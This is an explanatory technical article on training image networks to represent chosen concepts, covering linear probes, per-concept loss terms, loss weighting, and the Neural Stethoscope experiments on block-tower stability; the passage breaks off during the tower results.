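# Training a Network to Represent Chosen Concepts: Neural Stethoscopes and Per-Concept Loss Terms

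## Background: layers, concepts and probes

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a traffic sign, by computing one layer of numbers after another. Engineers choose the inputs and grade the outputs, but training determines what the layers in between represent, which may not match anything people have a word for. An engineer can try to make a layer represent a chosen property, such as "this sign contains the digit 3". To do this, the engineer labels images for the property, attaches a small extra output to an inner layer, and trains that output to predict the label while letting its errors adjust the layer underneath. If this works, the property becomes easy to read from the layer. Schwalbe (2022) named this approach single concept enforcement in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty methods for linking human concepts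 to the insides of networks.

Schwalbe wrote the review while working for Continental, a car supplier, and safety was a large part of the motive. An assessor who can find the concepts "eye" or "leg" inside a pedestrian detector can check its workings against common knowledge, such as the fact that eyes usually belong to something that can move, in addition to counting its mistakes.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

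For any one input, each unit in a layer produces a number. The list of these numbers is a vector, z, called the layer's activations. In image networks a layer is usually a stack of grids, one per "channel", and flattening the stack gives z, which can be long. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. One of its middle layers has 512 channels of 14 by 14 numbers each, so z has 100,352 entries.

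Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The encoder h is everything up to and including that layer, and computes z = h(x) from the input x. The decoder g is everything after it, and computes g(z), the prediction for the network's main task, rather than a reconstruction of the input. The whole network is then g(h(x)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split but calls the parts the "latent extractor" and "prediction head". Nothing in the network marks the cut, and choosing a different layer gives a different encoder and decoder.

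Later layers can rearrange information about the input, but they cannot recover what earlier layers have lost. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses an image of a lion to show why the arrangement matters. The raw bytes of the image file contain at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but a person can recognise the lion quickly enough to escape only from the picture. Similarly, a property may be present in z in the information-theoretic sense and still be very hard to extract. So when people say that a layer represents a property well, they usually mean that a simple calculation on z recovers it.

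### Training and the loss for a yes/no label

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of them. Training starts from random values and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on labelled examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

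new parameter = old parameter − (step size) × (slope of the loss in that parameter)

The computer calculates the slopes one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. This procedure is called backpropagation, and training repeats it many thousands of times. A layer therefore changes only in response to errors whose slopes reach it. The methods below differ mainly in which errors reach which layers.

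For a yes/no label the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy. Let c be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be the probability that the network assigns to "present". The loss is

−[c · ln p + (1 − c) · ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the network gives probability 0.8 to "contains the digit 3". If the sign contains a 3, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it does not, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way, and a probability of 0.99 for the wrong answer gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes affect the parameters most.

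### Concepts and concept embeddings

A concept is a property that people can name and label in an input. Schwalbe's examples include whole scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts ("head"), materials, textures and colours. She is mainly interested in concepts that the network's output does not include, such as body parts for a pedestrian detector. Kůr and colleagues define a concept more abstractly as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and values in between mean present to some degree.

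In practice, people define the function with examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define "striped" by supplying a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones. This is convenient, but the concept then includes whatever else the examples have in common. When they built a "CEO" concept from photographs and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear.

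The standard way to locate a concept in a layer is to feed both sets of examples through the encoder, collect the activations, and fit a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart. The classifier computes a score w · z + b from the activations z, where w is a vector of weights, one per unit, and b is a constant. Activations with a score of zero form a flat surface, which is a plane in three dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Inputs with the concept should fall on one side of it and inputs without it on the other. The direction of w, which is perpendicular to the surface (its "normal vector"), is the concept embedding, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector.

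For example, a probe on a layer with two units might have weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −2. An input with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−score) converts to a probability of 0.95. An input with activations (1, 2) scores −2, or a probability of 0.12. Moving the activations z along w raises the score more than moving them the same distance in any other direction, which is why people treat w as the direction of "more of the concept".

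These vectors can be meaningless, because even a classifier fitted to two random sets of images has a normal vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and keeping only concepts that give consistent results. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) notes that vectors for one concept can also be inconsistent across layers, entangled with those of other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. Accuracy on inputs that the classifier has not seen is a safer measure. Schwalbe's review accordingly measures how well a layer embeds a concept by the best performance that a simple concept classifier can reach.

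### Probes and concept heads

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same object. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers and blocked backpropagation from the classifiers into the network, so each classifier's errors adjusted only its own weights. Their diagrams mark this one-way connection with a diode symbol.

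Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to predict which of 1,000 object classes an image belonged to. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost continuously to 31% after the last. This happened even though the middle layers weren't trained to suit a linear classifier, since the loss acts directly only on the final output. These probes predicted the network's own classes, but Alain and Bengio pointed out that probes could predict any other label, and later researchers have mostly used them to predict concepts.

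They also found that in a small network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training. A probe can therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing. It measures whether information is available to a simple classifier, not whether the rest of the network uses it.

A concept head can have the same wiring as a probe, with activations as input and the probability of the concept as output, but it is trained differently. A probe's error never changes the network, whereas a concept head's error flows back into the encoder, so the encoder's parameters are trained on both the main task's loss and the concept's loss. Alain and Bengio recognized this distinction. They raised the idea of training a network so that certain layers become useless to linear classifiers, and remarked that one would then be "no longer dealing with non-invasive probes".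 The Neural Stethoscopes of Fuchs and colleagues (2018) combine reading, promoting and suppressing a concept in a single device.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers added extra outputs to networks long before they became interested in what networks represent. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to steer a simulated car from a single line of 32 pixels. Some of the networks also learned to predict eight other things from the same images and hidden layer, including the number of lanes, the position of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface. The extra outputs reduced the steering error by 16%, from 0.069 for the best network trained on steering alone to 0.058. Performance on most of the other tasks improved too.

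Caruana's medical example shows why one would want a property as an output instead of an input. He wanted to estimate pneumonia patients' risk before they were admitted to hospital. His past records included 35 laboratory results, but new patients would not have these yet, so he made the network predict them during training instead of using them as inputs. In earlier work, Caruana had traced all the benefits of training on several tasks to the summing of the tasks' error gradients at the shared hidden layer. Single concept enforcement relies on the same mechanism. But Caruana cared only about accuracy, and said outright that he was not concerned with whether people could understand what the network had learned.

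Deep image networks brought back extra outputs for a different reason. Szegedy and colleagues worried that gradients would fade on their way back through 22 layers, so they attached two auxiliary classifiers to the middle of GoogLeNet. They multiplied the classifiers' losses by 0.3, added them to the main loss, and discarded the classifiers after training. Both classifiers predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, so neither was trained on a separate concept. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) cast doubt on the original explanation. It reported that the side branches made no visible difference early in training, and that removing the lower one did not harm the final quality. Networks with a side branch did perform slightly better near the end of training, which the paper attributed to regularization, meaning reduced overfitting.

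Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, came closer to concept heads as Schwalbe describes them. They supervised hidden layers at increasing depths with named properties, such as an object's orientation, on the way to the main task of locating the object's parts. They also noticed that the same formula, a weighted sum of losses each attached at some depth, covers their method, multitask learning and the earlier deeply supervised nets. Multitask learning attaches every loss to the last hidden layer, while deeply supervised nets attach a loss for the main label to every hidden layer.

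A toy example in their paper shows how labels for a network's inner values can rule out a wrong solution that fits the training data. The network has one unit per layer, and each layer multiplies its input, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The true rule is 3x − 2 in the first layer and z − 7 in the second, where z is the first layer's output. It gives 0 for the training inputs 1, 2 and 3. The wrong rule x − 1 followed by 3z − 10 also gives 0 for all three, but at x = 4 it gives 0 when the right answer is 3. The training outputs can't distinguish the two rules, but labels for z would, because at x = 3 the true first layer produces 7 and the wrong one produces 2. This is an easy case for the method because the inner value is part of the correct computation by construction. We don't know whether the same is true of a concept that somebody chose because it has a name.

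### Single concept enforcement and its neighbours

In Schwalbe's review, single concept enforcement means adding outputs for chosen concepts to a network and including their predictions in the loss. Her leading example, which she and Schels proposed in 2020, attaches a single neuron per concept and adds its weighted negative log-likelihood to the training objective. The main output does not have to pass through these neurons.

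She contrasts this with post-hoc analysis, which uses probes or similar tools to look for concepts in a finished network without changing it. Post-hoc analysis works on networks trained by others, whereas enforcement, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes, requires control over the training process. But post-hoc analysis can fail because the network may not represent the concept in a usable form. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, while grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Linear probes on a standard network had an average error of 0.68, and networks trained on the concepts had 0.53. For 112 attributes of birds, the error rates were 9% and 3%.

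The trained networks in that comparison were concept bottleneck models, which are stricter than single concept enforcement. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes its main output from those predictions alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can therefore intervene by correcting the value and see how the grade changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values, the error in the X-ray grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

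The decoder reads the concept units, but this doesn't guarantee that it uses only the concepts, because the predicted values can carry information about the answer beyond whether each concept is present. This leakage remains a standard complaint in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), along with the cost of labelling every training image.

Single concept enforcement may not let us change a network's main output by editing a concept. Koh and colleagues also trained networks with an auxiliary concept loss and no bottleneck. These had 16.2% error on bird species, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues set these networks aside because they predict the concepts and the main output in separate branches from the same activations, so changing the concept head's output from "bone spur" to "no bone spur" doesn't change the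 predicted grade. One could try to edit the activations instead, but it is unclear how to change only that concept.

Experiments on concept heads therefore need to test whether the concept loss makes the concept easier to read from the layer on new inputs. They also need to test whether the decoder uses the concept, so that changing its represented value in the activations would change the main output.

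## How a concept loss term changes a layer

### The total loss

Suppose an engineer attaches heads for K concepts to one layer of a network. Training then minimizes

L = L_main + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂ + … + λ_K·L_K

Here L_main is the loss on the main task, L_k is the concept loss of head k, and the loss weight λ_k sets how much an error on concept k counts. The simplest choice is to use the same λ for every concept.

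Different parts of the network learn from different terms of this sum. *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization* (Graziani, Otálora and colleagues, 2020) gives the updates for a network that detects tumours in tissue images. The decoder's updates depend only on L_main, because its parameters don't affect the concept predictions. Each head's updates depend only on that head's own concept loss. Only the encoder's updates depend on the whole sum, so a concept loss changes the layer only by changing the encoder.

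Implementations differ in one detail. Graziani and colleagues multiply a head's own update by its λ. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, leave λ out of the head's update and use it only in the encoder's. Their head therefore keeps learning when λ is zero, in which case it is an ordinary probe. (A negative λ reverses the encoder's update and suppresses the concept.)

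### The gradient at the activations

For a head with one neuron, we can work out exactly which way the concept loss pushes the activations. The head computes a score s = w · z + b and a probability p = sigmoid(s). Its loss is the cross-entropy given earlier, with c = 1 if the input has the concept and c = 0 if it doesn't. The chain rule needs three slopes:

slope of the loss in p = (p − c) / (p(1 − p))

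slope of p in s = p(1 − p)

slope of s in z = w

When we multiply them, the factors p(1 − p) cancel. Including the loss weight, the gradient with respect to the activations is

λ(p − c)w = λ(sigmoid(w · z + b) − c)w

Gradient descent moves the activations against the gradient. If the input has the concept, then c = 1 and p − c is negative, so the activations move along w. If the input lacks the concept, p − c is positive and they move against w. Over many examples, the concept loss separates the activations of the two groups along the direction of w.

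The length of the gradient, which sets the strength of the pull, is λ times |p − c| times the length of w. It is close to its maximum, λ times the length of w, when the head is confidently wrong about an input, and a hundredth of that maximum when the input has the concept and p = 0.99. Most of the change therefore happens to inputs near the head's decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

The push is zero in directions perpendicular to w, so the concept loss doesn't directly remove other information from the layer or stop the layer from storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere. The decoder doesn't appear in the formula, so the concept loss doesn't make the main output depend on w.

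### One step with numbers

Suppose a layer has two units and the input has the concept, so c = 1. Let z = (0.2, 1.0), w = (1, 0), b = 0 and λ = 1, with a step size of 1 and w held fixed.

The score is 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55 and a loss of −ln 0.55 = 0.60. The gradient is (0.55 − 1) · (1, 0) = (−0.45, 0). Subtracting it moves the activations to (0.65, 1.0), which raises the probability to 0.66 and lowers the loss to 0.42. The second unit doesn't change because its weight in w is 0.

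Now suppose another input produces the same activations but lacks the concept. Its gradient is (0.55, 0), so its activations move to (−0.35, 1.0). After one step, the two inputs' activations are 1 unit apart along w.

### What real training adds

This example moves z directly, but real training moves z by changing the encoder's weights. Consider a linear encoder, z = Ax, where x is the input and A is a matrix of weights. A gradient step on A moves z in the same direction as a direct step would, but multiplies the distance by x · x. If x · x = 0.5, the first unit in the example rises by 0.225 instead of 0.45.

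The same step also moves the activations of every other input x′, by a distance proportional to x · x′. If x · x′ = 0.4, the first unit's activation for x′ rises by 0.18, whether or not x′ has the concept. If x′ lacks the concept, a later step based on its own error has to reverse the rise. The rule is more complicated in a deep encoder, but inputs still share weights, so a change made for one image carries over to images that the encoder represents similarly, which is how a concept can generalize to new images.

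Training also changes w and b. The gradient for w is λ(p − c)z, so in the example w moves from (1, 0) to (1.09, 0.45) and b from 0 to 0.45. If we apply only this update and leave z at (0.2, 1.0), the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.28, more than it fell when we moved the activations. A falling concept loss is therefore weak evidence that the layer has changed, since the head may have become better at predicting the concept from the same activations. A fairer test is to train one network with the concept loss and one without, freeze both, fit a new probe to each, and compare the probes on unseen inputs.

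### Forms of head

Besides the single neuron per concept, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposed one neuron for each concept at each image location. These options differ a lot in size, as the table shows with parameter counts for the GoogLeNet layer described earlier, which has 512 channels of 14 by 14 numbers. The two-layer head has 100 hidden units, a number chosen for illustration.

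| Head | Predictions per image | Parameters | Direction for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron on all of z | 1 | 100,353 | One, with separate weights for each position |
| One neuron on channel averages | 1 | 513 | One, in the space of channels |
| 1×1 convolution | 196 | 513 | One, in the space of channels |
| 3×3 convolution | 196 | 4,609 | One, in the space of 3×3 patches |
| Two-layer network on all of z | 1 | 10,035,401 | Can differ from input to input |

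A neuron that takes all of z as input has to learn separately what a "3" looks like in each part of the image. Averaging each channel over the grid first avoids this, and Graziani and colleagues do it before further layers and linear heads. But if the head takes the averages directly as input, the concept loss pushes the activations at all 196 positions equally, so those for a patch of sky change as much as those for the digit.

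A 1×1 convolution applies the same neuron at each position in the grid, so its outputs also show where the concept is. Each position has its own label and its own gradient, λ(p − c)w, so the activations move along w only where the concept is present. The engineer therefore needs labels that show the location, such as an outline of the digit or its centre point. These labels are imbalanced. If the digit covers 4 positions, the activations at the other 192 move against w. Schwalbe reports that she and Schels used windows larger than one position to give each prediction more context.

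The Neural Stethoscope of Fuchs and colleagues has two layers, with a function called ReLU between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. When they used it to promote a concept, they attached it to the last layer before the main output, where it affected the network most. Two layers can read concepts that a single neuron can't, but this also removes the guarantee of a single direction. Suppose that inputs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a concept and inputs with (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't. No straight line separates the two groups. A two-layer head can still compute

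s = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁) − 0.5

which is 0.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second, so it classifies all four correctly. At (1, 0) the score rises fastest in the direction (1, −1), and at (0, 1) in the direction (−1, 1), which is exactly opposite. The concept loss would push these two inputs away from each other, even though both have the concept.

With a linear head, the push always lies along w. If the head is accurate on new inputs, w is a direction that separates the concept. Someone who wants a concept embedding as defined earlier should use a linear head, because an accurate two-layer head shows only that a small network can recover the concept.

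### Correlated concepts

Two concepts that usually occur together can end up with almost the same direction, even in a layer that distinguishes them perfectly. Suppose unit 1 is +1 when concept A is present and −1 when it is absent, and unit 2 does the same for concept B. Each concept is present in half of the training images, and the two labels agree in 90% of them.

Both heads start with zero weights, so every probability is 0.5. The first update to each head is then proportional to the average of (c − 0.5)z, which is (0.5, 0.4) for concept A and (0.4, 0.5) for concept B. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.98, so after this update the heads are only 13 degrees apart, though the ideal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular.

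Further training moves the two heads' weight vectors apart, but only through the 10% of images whose labels differ. These images also have little effect on the encoder at first. If both heads have weights w and output probability 0.5, then for an image with A but not B, one head pushes the activations by 0.5λw and the other by −0.5λw, so the pushes cancel. If the labels agree in every training image, no amount of training on them will separate the concepts.

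Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a related result for a model in which every label is a linear function of normally distributed inputs plus noise. At the start of training, the cosine between two tasks' gradients has the same sign as the correlation between their labels. This holds for "whitened" gradients, which are rescaled to remove correlations among the inputs, but it need not hold for the raw gradients used in ordinary training.

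Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a term that is meant to keep concepts apart. They point out that cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities without requiring any particular separation in the layer. Their concept orthogonal loss compares the activations of every pair of images in a training batch:

L_orth = (1 − d₁) + μ|d₂|

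For each concept, d₁ is the sum of the cosines between the activations of images with the same label, and d₂ is the corresponding sum for images with different labels. Minimizing L_orth makes activations similar within each group and perpendicular between groups. The number μ sets the balance between these two effects, and another weight sets how much L_orth counts in the total loss.

On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, this term raised the concept accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck model from 93.2% to 96.4%. The gain was smaller, from 96.6% to 97.2%, for a bottleneck model whose concept predictor was trained separately. The comparison covered only bottleneck models, so we don't know whether a concept head beside an ordinary decoder would gain as much.

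It is also unclear how far the term solves the problem of parallel directions, because it compares images rather than the heads' weights. Consider two images that share concept A but differ on concept B. Their cosine enters d₁ because they share A and d₂ because they differ on B. If μ = 1 and d₂ is positive, the two contributions cancel, so the term has no effect on the pairs that distinguish A from B. A larger μ would push these images apart, and a smaller one would pull them together. Higher concept accuracy doesn't show that the concepts' directions became perpendicular, because it only measures how well the heads predict the concepts.

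Perpendicular directions may not always be desirable either. If red rims and round shapes really go together on traffic signs, it isn't an error for a layer to reflect this. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou leave for future work the question of which concepts to separate.

### When the concept loss conflicts with the main task

Training updates the encoder using the sum of the gradients of all the losses, and a step that lowers the total loss can still raise one of the individual losses. In *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) state that a small enough step raises a loss if that loss's gradient has a negative dot product with the summed gradient.

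With one concept, this gives a range of safe values for λ. Let u be the gradient of the main loss in the encoder's parameters and v the gradient of the concept loss, so that the summed gradient is u + λv. If u · v is positive or zero, a small step raises neither loss. If u · v is negative, the main loss rises when

λ > (u · u) / |u · v|

and the concept loss rises when

λ < |u · v| / (v · v)

For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.5, 1). The gradients conflict, since u · v = −0.5. But the main loss rises only if λ is above 2, and the concept loss only if λ is below 0.4, so any λ between 0.4 and 2 lowers both. Such a range always exists unless u and v point in exactly opposite directions, so a negative dot product doesn't by itself mean that one task is harming the other.

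Because u and v change at every step, a constant λ may be inside the range for one batch of images and outside it for the next. With many concepts, each condition also depends on the other heads' gradients. Khosrowshahli and colleagues add that popular optimizers rescale the step, so the network may not move along the summed gradient, and that a temporary rise in one loss may be acceptable if the total improves. The condition identifies interference in a single step, which doesn't establish that the finished network will be worse.

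### Choosing the loss weights

The usual way to choose λ is to try several constants and keep the best. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained networks to both label the objects in street scenes and estimate depth. Depending on the weights, the depth error ranged from 0.573 to 0.664 pixels, compared with 0.640 for a network that learned only depth. Learning to label objects therefore improved or worsened the depth estimates depending on the weights. Each trial can take days on a large network, so an exhaustive search is impractical when each of ten concepts has its own λ.

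The choice of λ also depends on the concept's units. Some concepts are quantities, such as the average area of the nuclei in a tissue image. For these, Graziani and colleagues use a linear output with a squared error. The gradient at the activations becomes 2λ(s − c)w, which grows with the size of the error and has no upper limit. Switching from square micrometres to a smaller unit makes the values larger, so the same λ produces a much larger gradient. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the size of its gradient never exceeds λ times the length of w.

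An obvious shortcut is to let the network learn the λs along with everything else. This fails because the easiest way to reduce a weighted sum of losses is to reduce the weights, and Kendall and colleagues note that they quickly fall to zero. Their alternative treats each task as having its own level of noise, σ, which is the same for all inputs. For a quantity, they assume that the true value is normally distributed around the network's prediction with standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus log σ, plus a constant. For a classification, they divide the scores by σ² before converting them to probabilities, which makes the predictions less confident when σ is large. With one quantity (L₁, a squared error) and one classification (L₂, a cross-entropy), the total is approximately

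L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The approximation comes from the classification term and becomes exact as σ₂ approaches 1. Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the network's other parameters. A large σ reduces a task's weight, but the log σ term penalizes large values of σ, so the weights don't shrink to zero. In practice the network learns log σ² instead of σ, which avoids dividing by zero and keeps every weight positive.

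We can also calculate the task weights this method learns. Holding L₂ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to σ₂ to zero gives σ₂² = 2L₂, so the weight is 1/(2L₂). The same calculation for L₁ gives 1/(2L₁). Each task's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its current loss. A concept with a cross-entropy of 0.05 would get a weight of 10, while a concept that the head predicts no better than chance, with a cross-entropy of 0.69, would get 0.72.

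Uncertainty weighting gives less weight to concepts with a high loss, which makes sense if the loss is high because the labels are noisy. But the loss may instead be high because the layer doesn't represent the concept yet, and then the concept that most needs enforcing gets the least weight. An engineer who requires a particular concept, for a safety argument for instance, may do better to set its λ by hand.

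Noisy labels are a concern, though, because people often disagree about concepts. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, took ten pairs of diseases from a set of chest X-rays and gave random labels to 20% of the images for one disease in each pair. They weighted each task according to how much of its labels fitted a pattern shared across tasks. On average, this improved the area under the curve, a standard measure of classification, by 1.0 percentage point over equal weights and by 0.4 points over uncertainty weighting.

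Uncertainty weighting is still used. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) applies it to a network that grades three features of diseased tissue, and combines it with a constraint that keeps the tasks' representations perpendicular. The paper describes tuning the weights by hand as brittle.

### Elaborate weighting against a tuned constant

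Researchers have proposed many other methods that adjust the loss weights during training or combine the gradients to avoid conflict, but they dispute whether these methods beat a plain weighted sum. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that simply adding up the losses matched or beat the complex methods once they applied standard regularization.

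*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) tested this claim on harder problems. The table shows the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so a negative number means that sharing a network lowered performance.

| Problem | Equal weights | Tuned constants | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits: classify one, redraw the other | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
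| Street scenes: three tasks, 19 object classes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules: 11 chemical properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the specialized methods, but tuned constants did nearly as well. However, Gama and Grassi got those constants by first running a specialized method and averaging the weights it produced. Results could also vary widely between runs with the same constants, from about −50% to −95% for one set used on the molecules. On the digits, uncertainty weighting scored −13.7%, worse than equal weights, mostly because the network redrew the second digit badly.

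They also found that the cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient can help predict when equal weights are good enough. It was about 0.7 on problems where equal weights matched the specialized methods, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. An engineer could measure this early in training to decide whether a careful search for λ is worthwhile.

Newer results are no more decisive. Khosrowshahli and colleagues compared a fixed weighted sum with several methods of combining gradients. In a test with 100 object classes, some of them rare, weighting and sampling the classes equally raised accuracy from 39.0% to 42.5%. The best gradient method added only 0.4 points to this, and with one version of another method accuracy dropped to 29.2%. Across their experiments, the gradient methods took 2% to 64% longer to run.

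They did find a large improvement in a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. A standard measure of reconstruction error fell from 79.0 to 46.6. But at every stage of training, the successful method moved the network in the same direction as the weighted sum and changed only the step size. The gain therefore can't have come from resolving a conflict between gradients, and using the weighted sum with a different step size might have achieved much of it.

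*AutoScale* (2025) likewise reports that large studies often find a weighted sum as good as the alternatives or better. It identifies the remaining problem as finding good weights without many training runs.

Most of these studies treat all tasks as equally important, whereas a concept head is added to a network with one main task. Gama and Grassi explicitly excluded that case. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) is closer to it, giving the main task a weight of 1 and the others smaller weights. It reports that equalizing the gradients' sizes worked better with weights found by a search between 0.1 and 0.5 than with a constant 0.1, and better still when combined with a form of uncertainty weighting. Elaborate weighting may therefore help more here than in the general case, but the goal in that paper was the main task's performance. Concept enforcement would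 also require checking how well a new probe can predict each concept.

On this evidence, it is sensible to start with a constant λ, tune it on images kept out of training, and record both the main accuracy and the concept accuracy for each value. A more complex method is worth using only if it gives better results.

### How much room the layer has

Whether tasks interfere also depends on the size of the layer they share. Wu and colleagues prove this for a network with a linear shared layer of r units, a linear head for each of k tasks, and a squared-error loss. Each task predicts one number. If r is at least k, there is an optimal solution in which every task makes exactly the predictions it would make if trained alone, because the layer can give each task its own direction. The tasks then don't interfere, but they also don't benefit from one another's data. If r is smaller than k, some tasks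 may have to share directions, which helps if their best directions are similar and hurts if they aren't.

Their experiments with a language network showed the same trade-off. They trained it on six sentence classification tasks and varied the size of the shared layer from 5 to 500 units. The shared layer worked best with 100 units, while the best separate networks had 1,205 units in total. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy fell on two tasks, from 85.7% to 78.7% for classifying questions and from 91.5% to 89.5% for recognizing subjective sentences.

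Khan gives a more general limit, which is that the information a layer carries about each task, added up over all tasks, can't exceed the layer's capacity plus the redundancy among the labels. Ten independent yes/no concepts, each present half the time, need 10 bits of capacity. If all ten labels are always identical, the redundancy is 9 bits and 1 bit of capacity is enough. So as unrelated concepts are added to a layer of fixed capacity, it eventually can't carry full information about all of them.

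A typical image network is probably far from that limit, since a layer with hundreds of channels can hold much more than 10 bits, but interference can still appear well before it. When Gama and Grassi replaced a 50-layer encoder with an 18-layer one, the conflict between gradients hardly changed, but it grew when they added a third task. Training has to find a good arrangement from limited data, and it may fail even when one exists.

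The result of Wu and colleagues implies that enforcing a single concept may not change how the network computes its main output. In a wide layer, the encoder can satisfy the concept loss by adding a new direction for the concept without changing the directions the decoder uses. The concept head would then be accurate and the main task unharmed. A narrower layer makes it harder to add a separate direction, but may lower accuracy on the main task.

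## Neural Stethoscopes: experiments on simulated block towers

Fuchs and colleagues used simulated images to study why a concept loss helps or harms a network. This is hard to say with photographs, because nobody knows exactly how the concept relates to the main task. Their network predicts from an image whether a tower of blocks will fall. The concept is a visual cue that seems relevant to stability but doesn't determine it, and the simulation let them set how often the cue agreed with the right answer. They first released the work in 2018 and published it at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2019.

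Networks had already beaten people at this task on pictures of real towers, but it was unclear what the networks had learned. One earlier study covered parts of each picture to find which ones mattered. In 80% of cases, those parts lay in a box around the point where the tower failed. This shows where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network uses them. It could be computing a centre of mass or just detecting a block that sticks out.

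### Global and local stability

A tower with one block per level stands if, at every interface between two blocks, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area where the two blocks touch. Fuchs and colleagues call this global stability, which the network's main output predicts. Local stability applies the same test to only the block directly above each interface, ignoring any blocks higher up. A locally unstable block is easy to see because it hangs too far over the one below, but the tower may still stand.

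For example, if identical blocks are 2 units wide, a single block stays up if its centre is less than 1 unit from the centre of the block below. In a tower of three blocks, each 0.8 units to the right of the last, every block passes this local test. The tower still falls, because the joint centre of mass of the top two blocks is 1.2 units to the right of the bottom block's centre. In a second tower, the second block is 1.2 units to the right of the first, so it fails the local test, and the third is only 0.4 units to the right of the first. This tower stands because the third block acts as a counterweight, which puts the joint centre of mass of the top two 0.8 units to the right of the bottom block's centre.

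Combining the two labels gives four types of tower. Fuchs and colleagues call a tower easy if the local cue gives the right answer (types A and D) and hard if it gives the wrong one (types B and C). They simulated 1,000 towers of each type with random colours, textures and lighting, and rendered each from 16 camera angles, for a total of 64,000 images. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The main network was Inception-v4, a successor to GoogLeNet that had the best results on this task at the time.

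### What the network learned without help

Before using any concept loss, Fuchs and colleagues trained the network on three selections of towers and tested it on all four types. The table gives its accuracy at predicting global stability.

| Tower type | Local | Global | Trained on all | Trained on easy | Trained on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | stable | stable | 99% | 98% | 35% |
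| B (hard) | stable | unstable | 94% | 65% | 67% |
| C (hard) | unstable | stable | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| D (easy) | unstable | unstable | 97% | 97% | 66% |
| Average | | | 96% | 82% | 51% |

The network trained on easy towers made 13 times as many errors on hard towers as on easy ones. In its training images, an overhanging block always meant a falling tower, so it could get every answer right from the overhang alone. A network that used only the overhang would get every hard tower wrong, but this one got 66% of them right, so it must have learned something about global stability too.

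These figures also show roughly how closely the predictions follow the cue, because a prediction matches the cue when it is right on an easy tower or wrong on a hard one. If a test set has equal numbers of easy and hard towers, the correlation between predictions and true local stability is about the accuracy on easy towers minus the accuracy on hard ones. This difference is 0.31 for the network trained on easy towers and 0.04 for the network trained on all towers.

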